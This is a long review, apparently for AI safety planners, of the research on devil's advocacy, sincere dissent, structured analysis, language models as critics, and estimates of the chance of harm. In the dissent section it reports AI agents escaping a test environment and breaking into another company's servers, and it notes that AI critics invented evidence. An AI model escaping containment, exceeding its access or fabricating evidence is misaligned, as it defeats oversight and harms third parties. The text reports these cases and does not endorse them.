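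By the 1980s, researchers were arguing about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry was better. In *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) combined the results statistically to try to settle the dispute, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. Since the two reviews disagree, the difference between the methods is probably small or dependent on the task. In a second meta-analysis (1990), Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach.

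Later experiments gave mixed results on whether devil's advocacy works better than dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, had groups solve a case problem either face to face or by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a messier planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. But in the two experiments reported in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran a simulated company, and dialectical inquiry left the companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did.

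The claim that either kind of conflict is better than none has firmer support. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations than their members had produced alone, on average. That is a modest standard, since a group could also beat its average member by deferring to its best one.

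Conflict can strain working relationships. In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations than consensus, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again. Laboratory groups break up after the session, so the strain doesn't affect later work. AI safety is a small field where the same people meet again as colleagues, grant-makers and applicants, so they may be reluctant to repeat a method that sharpens criticism. The strain is not inevitable, since participants in the simulated-company experiments were happiest with dialectical inquiry.

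Fjermestad noticed that case studies of real organisations favour dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The organisations had practising managers and a leader who took part, whereas the experimental groups were mostly students without a leader. One exception is *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), which studied fast-rising middle managers. Having a leader may make a debate between two plans productive, because someone has to judge it. The case studies may also leave out organisations that tried dialectical inquiry and disliked it.

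The tasks limit the evidence as much as the participants do. In several of the early experiments that favoured devil's advocacy, people predicted companies' price-to-earnings ratios from other financial figures. The ratios could not react to the predictions, so these experiments could not test whether critics foresee how rivals and governments will react to a strategy. Other experiments used case problems, but nobody carried out the recommendations, so the evidence shows only that the plans were better on paper.

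### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have the longest experience of making criticism routine. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a 2004 US law required analysts to use "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to reduce bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

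An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates each pairing from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis, and favors the one with the least evidence against it. A red team could use the same table to judge whether the reporting law would increase the number of known incidents, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

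*Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of how ignoring the positive ratings can produce strange results. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has one piece mildly in its favour, one mildly against it and three that are neutral. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so the method ranks B above A.

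The same researchers ran the most direct test of the method in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019). They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use it or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues such as the man's age and languages. The correct answer was a tribe with a 46 percent probability. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer.

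Training helped analysts recognise which clues were informative, but it did not make them more accurate. Their probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). One likely reason is that the procedure has no step for considering the size of each tribe. Only 3 of the trained analysts took it into account, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the instruction to rely solely on the evidence against each hypothesis.

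This was a small experiment, and 14 of the untrained analysts drew a similar table without being told to, which made the groups more alike. A larger study avoided another objection, that real evidence is never so precise. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence was worded vaguely, with terms such as "likely", and came from informants of varying reliability. People who used the method were no more consistent in their reasoning than those who did not. The paper also describes an experiment in which the pooled judgments of mock analysts were more accurate before they used the method than after.

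Defenders of the method can cite a study of 24 people in which it reduced confirmation bias, though only among those with no experience of analysis. They can also argue that a table helps most when there is too much evidence to remember, and the tribe and graffiti tasks did not have that much. Dhami and colleagues think the opposite is more likely, since a method that does not help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. In either case, agencies were wrong to assume that a structured technique cannot do harm, because a check on bias can backfire if it makes people overlook something they would otherwise have used.

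Simple arithmetic worked better. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100 percent, and Mandel and colleagues cut the average error by 35 percent by adjusting them to total 100 percent. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people. A red team can do the same with little effort by having each member write down an estimate before the discussion.

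### Language models as devil's advocates

A person who plays devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly for something they do not believe, and colleagues may resent them for it. A language model is an attractive substitute because it has no friendships or career to protect. In an early test in 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues added one as devil's advocate to teams making risk predictions. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), it could improve the teams' decisions under the right conditions.

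*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment since then, in which 414 people in groups of three had to pick the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so a group could find the right one only by pooling what it knew. In two thirds of the groups, a model that did not know the answer followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members, or play devil's advocate when everyone agreed too quickly.

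With the model, 52 of 92 groups (56.5 percent) agreed on the correct candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6 percent) without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the devil's advocate, because most groups received summaries as well. Groups with the model also sent about 60 percent more messages of agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously. Since a group had to be unanimous to count as correct, some of the gain may have come from the model helping members reach agreement.

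People in the minority benefited less than one might hope. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could withhold a quarter of the maximum payment from the junior, and the instructions gave the junior reasons to prefer a riskier choice. The groups discussed a promotion and a business contract, once on their own and once with a model that argued against the emerging consensus after every eight messages.

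Both juniors and seniors were more satisfied when the model took part. Juniors' rating of the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale. But their sense that it was safe to speak did not rise significantly (from 3.67 to 4.08), and it stayed about two points below that of the seniors, who still controlled the bonus. With only 12 juniors, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. It also did not measure whether the decisions were better, so people may have felt better about a decision only because they had first heard objections to it.

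Only Han and Martelaro's experiment used an open-ended task, and it was a design problem, not a strategy with opponents. They asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report potholes, graffiti and other local problems. After the students wrote a first draft, one group reflected on its own, another followed written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and the third received objections, blunt by design, that a model generated on behalf of those people.

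Students reconsidered more and made more improvements with either the written instructions or the model than with reflection alone. Those who faced the model also produced and discarded more ideas than those with the instructions, and a red team for backfire needs to get people to discard ideas. However, a page of good questions provided much of the benefit without any AI. Nobody built the websites, so the experiment reached rung 3 and could not show whether the discarded ideas were the harmful ones.

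GiveWell has tested language models as critics of real plans, though without a comparison group. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how staff gave models GiveWell's research on six kinds of programme and a summary of the academic literature, then asked for about 15 criticisms of each. A report took about 75 minutes of staff time, compared with two weeks for a team of five. Only about 15 percent of the criticisms were useful. The rest were trivial or rested on misunderstandings, and some included invented details. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30 percent were useful. In a reply to *GiveWell's AI red teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, GiveWell said it had since built a better system from several AI agents.

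The models were most helpful on subjects that GiveWell had studied least. They rarely raised anything new about mosquito nets, which GiveWell knows very well. But several of their criticisms were about backfire, which the human red team had mostly neglected. One model's criticism was that children who receive preventive malaria drugs might be less likely to sleep under nets. Another's was that free chlorine dispensers could give local officials less reason to build piped water systems. The evidence cited for this included focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. GiveWell still considered the worry plausible, noted that even a two-year delay in piped water could do substantial harm, and planned to ask local officials about it.

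## Seeking out people who disagree

Many backfires depend on facts that the people involved know and a red team can only guess. For example, the local officials whom GiveWell planned to ask about piped water know what they would do if a charity installed free chlorine dispensers. Similarly, a developer's engineers know how they use benchmark scores, and a senator's staff know which existing rule the senator would trade away for a new one.

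One reason to seek out people who sincerely disagree is that they may have private information. They also tend to persist. Someone who thinks a plan is dangerous may raise the problem again next week, whereas a devil's advocate's job ends with the meeting. Sincere objections are also harder to dismiss, because a sincere colleague will keep disagreeing unless the planner changes the plan or the colleague's mind. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that people cannot argue with someone who is pretending.

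### The same words, sincere or assigned

Nemeth kept the wording of an objection the same to test whether listeners respond differently when the dissent is sincere. Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Every participant favoured a low award. Each saw pre-programmed messages that seemed to come from the other three members. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued for a high award as a personal opinion, or made the same argument because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

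Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their original position. Nemeth concludes that the latter group were convincing themselves they had been right all along. Devil's advocacy may therefore backfire, but Nemeth compares it with sincere dissent, and showing a backfire would require evidence that it left people more entrenched than no dissent at all.

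One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

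People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who faced any of the devil's advocates. The last kind of devil's advocate differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked for the objection, and this was enough to remove the benefit.

The experiment measured what people wrote alone afterwards, so it did not test whether groups would make better decisions. More creative solutions are not necessarily better, and reading a scripted objection on a screen is different from debating it. Assigned critics are still useful when no sincere critic is available, since Schwenk's second meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy works better than leaving a recommendation unchallenged.

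### Whether dissent leads to better decisions

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied confirmation bias in 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They formed groups of three in which either everyone favoured the same option or one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at preventing a one-sided search for information, partly because it affected how confident people were. The result is more relevant to real organisations than Nemeth's scripted exchanges because the participants were working adults who held their own opinions.

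A larger experiment, reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), measured whether groups of three students chose the best of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student saw only some of these facts. Everyone learned all the strengths of the weaker candidates, while those candidates' weaknesses were divided among the group. The best candidate therefore looked worse than the others to each student, and the group could discover this was wrong only by pooling what its members knew.

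The researchers asked each student for their preference before the discussion and used the answers to form groups. The table gives the results for the 135 groups in the analysis.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7 percent) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26 percent) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 26 (62 percent) |
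| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 19 (100 percent) |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups whose members agreed. The members of one unanimous group mentioned no facts and stopped talking once they had told one another whom they preferred and found that they agreed.

Dissent helped most when a dissenter was right. The difference between 26 and 62 percent is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but the researchers could not randomly assign who was right, and students who spotted the best candidate early may have been better at the task. The evidence that mistaken dissent helps is weaker. The difference between 7 and 26 percent was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no such benefit. Of the groups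 given conflicting information, 12 percent chose correctly, compared with 24 percent of those given information that favoured one option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the conflicting information had not reliably produced disagreement.

The amount of disagreement made almost no difference. Groups with a single dissenter chose correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for groups in which all three members disagreed. This suggests that planners should look for one well-informed objector before seeking more.

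### Combining real disagreement with a devil's advocate

A group may also need to stop something it has already started. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. They again formed groups that agreed or disagreed from the start, and assigned a devil's advocate in some of each. Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

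One explanation is that the disagreement gave the group a real alternative, while the assigned role guaranteed that someone would keep arguing for it. If so, an organisation with a sincere objector should also give that person a formal place on the agenda. But less escalation is not always better, because a project losing money may still be the best option left.

All these tasks resemble strategic choices in an important way, because a group forms a preference before it has gathered the relevant facts, but they also differ in several ways. The students choosing a pilot knew that a right answer existed and that the group held all the facts needed to find it, which no AI safety coalition can assume. They had to hire someone, so the experiment did not test whether dissent helps a group see when inaction would be better. The candidates did not change their behaviour in response to the choice,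 as a developer might after a new law. And the students disagreed because they had seen different facts or weighed them differently, whereas people who disagree about AI policy often want different things and may still disagree after sharing everything they know. The pilot-selection study shows better decisions on paper, which falls short of better results in the world (rung 4 on the evidence ladder).

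### How to find objectors and answer them

Suppose again that a coalition wants a law that fines AI developers for failing to report serious safety incidents. Before its first discussion, each member could privately write down how likely the law is to leave regulators knowing less than they do now, and why. If the answers differ widely, the coalition already has dissenters and should hear from them first. If the answers are nearly the same, the coalition resembles the 28 unanimous groups and should look outside for people who disagree.

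The coalition should look for people with different values, allies or expertise. A civil liberties lawyer might care more about the privacy of users whose conversations appear in the reports. A lobbyist for developers belongs to the opposing side. An accident investigator from another industry may support the coalition's aim but doubt that fines will achieve it. People from different backgrounds may still hold the same opinions. In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth gives the example of presidents' cabinets, whose members may differ in sex and race but were chosen for their loyalty and similar politics. A coalition that invites only critics it already likes will make the same mistake.

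Opponents have a motive to exaggerate. The lobbyist can help defeat the law by predicting that it will backfire, whether or not that is true. The coalition should therefore ask less about whether the law is a good idea and more about what the lobbyist's clients know first-hand, such as who decides whether to investigate a suspicious failure. It can then check the answers with former employees, who have less reason to protect their old employer.

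These conversations need to happen before the coalition hires lobbyists, announces a sponsor in the legislature or promises donors a campaign. After that, even members who accept an objection may be reluctant to admit it.

If the coalition cannot find a sincere objector, a demanding written exercise may be the best substitute. Nemeth describes how staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital decide to buy a stock, then spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about what they wrote. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter, but offers no data on whether it improves the firm's investments.

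The coalition should record each objection in the objector's own words, including how the objector expects the law to do harm, step by step, and any evidence that would change the objector's mind. The objector should confirm that the record is accurate, because planners can easily replace a difficult objection with a weaker one. The table gives three invented examples.

| Objection | Reply that does not answer it | Reply that answers it |
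|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a developer: "Our lawyers will tell us to stop investigating ambiguous failures." | Responsible companies would not do that. | The draft now requires companies to investigate certain kinds of failure, whether or not they turn out to be serious. |
| Accident investigator: "People hide mistakes when you fine them." | The fines are small. | The draft now exempts companies that report within 72 hours, and two former safety managers think this would change their company's behaviour. |
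| Lobbyist: "You will have to give up the rule on outside testing to get this passed." | We would never agree to that. | The members have signed a statement that they will withdraw their support if the bill weakens that rule. |

A reply counts as an answer to an objection if it changes the plan, gives evidence that one of the steps to harm is unlikely, or openly accepts the risk and names the person who accepts it. Citing the objector's motives does not count. Someone other than the plan's author should judge whether the reply is good enough. The objector doesn't have to be satisfied, since requiring that would give every opponent a veto.

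The Catholic Church has tried both assigned and authentic dissent. In 1587 it gave an official the job of arguing against each candidate for sainthood, and in 1983 it abolished the traditional post. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Spirituality & Health reports that the Church listened to Hitchens's argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that the criticism led to better scrutiny anyway, but we can't tell from the outcome whether the Church weighed the objection carefully or had already made up its mind.

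### Criticism contests and adversarial collaboration

Some organisations concerned with AI risk pay people to disagree with them. In 2022, organisers on the Effective Altruism Forum ran a contest for criticism of effective altruism, the movement that funds much AI safety work, and awarded about $120,000 to 31 of 341 entries. In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded six essays a total of $225,000 for challenging or refining its views on when very capable AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

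A contest can reach critics the organisers have never met, but the people being criticised usually write the rules and choose the winners. Essays that share the judges' style and assumptions have an advantage. Lobbyists and engineers at AI developers are unlikely to enter. A large number of entries is rung 1 evidence, since it shows only that people listed more objections.

The Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, designed a contest in 2022 that aimed for rung 2. It published its own probabilities for several questions about AI and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million, depending on how far an entry moved those probabilities. This committed the fund to saying whether an argument had changed its mind, which most contests don't require of their sponsors. FTX collapsed before the deadline, so nobody learned whether the idea worked.

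In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree on what evidence would settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, organised one on AI risk in 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI debated 11 sceptics, most of whom had excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They read each other's arguments and looked for events that would bring their views closer together.

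Both groups' views changed very little. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The participants expected that even the most informative events they could think of in the next few years would close only a small part of the gap between the groups.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes long discussion will produce agreement. It may still have been useful to learn that both sides understood the arguments and disagreed anyway, since planners could then stop assuming that critics are merely uninformed. But the participants were estimating how dangerous AI is, not whether a particular action would make it more dangerous. A coalition could give its collaboration a narrower question, such as whether companies will investigate fewer failures in the year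 after the law takes effect. Supporters and opponents could agree in advance how to count the investigations, and they would find out who was right much sooner than they would about the risk of extinction.

### When dissent costs people their jobs

Objectors inside a company often know the most about its plans and risk the most by speaking. In 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few details. Outsiders therefore learned that insiders were worried, but did not learn enough to judge whether their concerns were justified.

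A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the same problem. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

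OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that all three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

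The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

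Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal until the previous week. They denied leaking concerns about the company's latest model to the press, and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify limiting outside auditors' access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitment.

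The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot disclose without revealing confidential information, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But the dismissals could silence other people under either account. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and who does not know exactly which rule they broke, may decide it is safest not to talk to outside evaluators at all. The only public evidence of this effect is the researchers' own testimony. Better evidence would be a comparison of how often staff raised concerns internally and contacted outside evaluators before and after the dismissals.

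An organisation that relies on internal dissent can reduce this uncertainty by writing down in advance what employees may share with outside reviewers, who approves exceptions, and how to appeal against an accusation. Clear rules would protect confidential information and the people who raise concerns, but they would not help an employee whose managers wanted to punish dissent and were willing to invent a pretext.

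### Language models that support a junior member

A language model might let people with little power object without risking their jobs or bonuses. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to do this with 96 people in 24 groups. As in the 2025 experiment by Lee, Kim and colleagues, each group had three "seniors" who controlled a bonus and one "junior" with reasons to disagree with them. Each group made one decision without a model and one with it.

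In every group, the model argued against the majority after every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell that these objections came from the junior.

The private channel made juniors feel worse. The table gives their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

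| Juniors' rating | No model | Model argued on its own | Model also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors who could use the channel wrote more, about 709 characters compared with 578 without a model, though the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But some of them watched the seniors ignore their ideas. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Another said the words carried less weight because they did not come from a person. The channel had made authentic dissent look like an assigned role, which removed the advantage Nemeth's experiments had found.

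Juniors also had to decide what to say to the group and what to send to the model, then wait up to eight messages for the model to post. Some disliked how it reworded their ideas. One asked who would be responsible if the model's argument changed the decision.

These results are tentative because each half had only 12 juniors. The groups in which the model argued on its own may be the same groups as in the 2025 experiment, since the tasks match and the juniors' average safety rating with the model is 4.08 in both. If so, the improvement in satisfaction is not an independent finding. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old. People might pay more attention to a better model, but the seniors would still control the bonus. About 80 percent of all the groups' decisions matched what the seniors preferred.

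The experiment did not measure whether any of the decisions were good. The seniors were also free to ignore whatever the model posted. An organisation could instead have a trusted person pass on anonymous objections, tell everyone that they come from colleagues, and require a written reply to each. In a small team, though, colleagues may guess who wrote an objection from its content.

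## Estimating the chance that an action does harm

Planners can use a pre-mortem, a red team or a sincere objector to list ways a plan might do harm, but they need numerical estimates to weigh those harms against the plan's benefits.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that an action does harm, G the average gain if it helps, and L the average loss if it does harm. The action's expected value, meaning its average effect over many similar cases, is

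(1 − p)G − pL

This is positive as long as p is below the break-even probability, G/(G + L).

Suppose a coalition is considering a campaign for a rule that would require AI developers to get a government licence before they train their most powerful models. It thinks success would gain 10 points, where a point is some fixed reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, and a harmful result would lose 15, because a bad law is hard to repeal and would block better ones. If the chance of harm is 30 percent, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, and the campaign looks worthwhile. The break-even chance of harm is 10/25, or 40 percent. At 45 percent, the expected value is −1.25, so the campaign would be a bad idea even though it would still be more likely to help than to harm.

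The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If a bad law would do 30 points of harm instead of 15, the break-even probability falls to 25 percent, so a 30 percent chance of harm is too high.

Most campaigns change nothing. If this one has an 80 percent chance of making no difference, and the figures above apply to the other 20 percent, its expected value falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The break-even probability is still 40 percent, as long as p is the chance of harm if the campaign makes a difference. But the coalition might now do more good by spending its money on something else.

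An action can help or harm by any amount, so the coalition could represent its uncertainty as a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5. Zero is then 0.4 standard deviations below the mean, which puts the chance of harm at about 34 percent. Planners tend to be optimistic about their own projects, so the coalition might halve the mean to 1, which raises the chance of harm to about 42 percent. A statistician might instead correct for optimism by combining the estimate with an equally uncertain starting assumption of no effect. This also halves the mean, but it narrows the curve, so the chance of harm rises only to about 39 percent.

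In a bell curve with a mean above zero, the average gain is always larger than the average loss, so the curve cannot represent a campaign like this one, where a bad result would do more harm than a good result would do good.

### Studies that get the sign wrong

The coalition could replace some of its guesses with data, for example by testing its adverts on a sample of voters. But a small study can easily get the direction of an effect wrong, even if its result is statistically significant. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a Type S (for "sign") error in *Beyond Power Calculations*. The Type S error rate is the probability that an estimate has the wrong sign, given that it is statistically significant.

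Their main example is a 2007 paper by Kanazawa, which claimed that attractive parents have more daughters. In a sample of 2,972 people, 56 percent of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48 percent for everyone else. The 8-point difference was statistically significant, but its standard error was 3.3 points, so a difference smaller than about 6.5 points would not have been significant. Known influences on the sex of babies rarely shift the proportion of girls by more than a point or two.

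Gelman and Carlin worked out what a study of this size would find if the true difference were small. The table gives their results.

| True difference | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 46 percent | 77 times |
| 0.3 points | 40 percent | 25 times |
| 1 point | 19 percent | 8 times |

An advert test with about 460 people in each group would have the same standard error if roughly half of them supported licensing. If the adverts really raised support by one percentage point, nearly a fifth of the significant results from such tests would wrongly show a decrease. The coalition would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The chance of a significant result with the wrong sign would then be about one in a million.

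The Type S error rate describes how often a study misleads people when the true effect has a certain size, which users have to get from other evidence. It is different from p, but the coalition can use it to decide how far a study should change its estimate of p. Gelman does not usually apply it directly. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), he recommended the calculation to others but objected to summarising data by statistical significance at all. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers would do better to test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size that matters. The small advert test would be too noisy to determine the sign of the effect under any of these approaches.

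### How often well-meant programmes do harm

Nobody has a record of hundreds of AI licensing campaigns, but criminologists have tested hundreds of crime prevention programmes. Fifteen systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, an international research network, cover 574 studies and 645 measured effects. About 36 percent of the effects were beneficial, 61 percent were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero, and 3.4 percent (22 effects) were significantly harmful.

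Since p is the chance of harm if an action makes a difference, the coalition should leave out the unclear results. Of the roughly 254 clear effects, 22 were harmful, or about 9 percent. The true figure could be lower, because luck would produce about 16 statistically significant harmful results in 645 tests even if none of the programmes had any effect. It could also be higher, because small trials can miss real harm and evaluators may never release bad results. About two thirds of the harmful results came from unpublished work.

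Other evidence also suggests that harm is the exception. Pappas and Dent (2021), in *The 40-year debate*, combined 48 reviews of programmes for young offenders and found a small average benefit, roughly equivalent to reducing reoffending from 54.5 to 45.5 percent. But McCord (2003), in *Cures That Harm*, described five types of crime prevention programme that did harm even though their rationale, design and execution had all seemed promising.

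### Scared Straight

The best-known harmful programme began in the 1970s, when prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey tried to frighten teenagers away from crime. Young people who were in trouble, or seemed likely to be, visited the prison and listened to an aggressive presentation that often included exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 participants had obeyed the law for three months after their visit. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme, and a version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant.

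The documentary had no comparison group, so it could not show how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble anyway. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviews nine trials of prison visits that had one. The trials ran in eight American states between 1967 and 1992. Researchers assigned 946 young people to a visit or no visit, either at random or by alternation. Seven trials had usable figures on reoffending, though each measured it differently, such as by arrests or new court cases. An odds ratio above 1 means that the visits increased reoffending.

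| Trial | With the visit | Without the visit | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43 percent | 17 percent | 3.75 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17 percent | 12 percent | 1.51 |
| Michigan, 1979 | 0.69 offences each | 0.47 offences each | 1.05 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41 percent | 39 percent | 1.09 |
| Texas, 1981 | 36 to 39 percent | 28 percent | 1.48 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41 percent | 11 percent | 5.45 |
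| California, 1983 | 81 percent | 67 percent | 2.09 |

The trials' combined odds ratio is 1.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. If 40 percent of a group would have reoffended without a visit, about 53 percent would do so after one. Only the 1967 Michigan trial and the New Jersey trial had statistically significant results on their own. But the visited group reoffended more often in all seven trials, which would have a 1 in 128 chance of happening if the visits had no effect. The New Jersey trial had a serious flaw, because three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers did not assign them correctly. Excluding that trial lowers the odds ratio to 1.47, which is still statistically significant.

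People who took part could not tell that the visits were doing harm. In Illinois, every participant, parent and teacher surveyed supported the programme. In California, the visits improved teenagers' attitudes on all eight measures, yet more of them were arrested. An AI safety group could make the same mistake if it judged a workshop for officials by how much the officials said they learned.

*Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021), a later and less damning analysis, combined 13 studies with 1,536 participants and found no significant overall effect. It included longer follow-ups, which Petrosino and colleagues had left out, and results were better when more time had passed. But it also counted school visits by former prisoners and combined offending with outcomes such as attitudes. The programmes improved attitudes,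 but the California trial shows that attitudes can improve while behaviour gets worse, so the earlier review is better evidence on whether prison visits cause crime.

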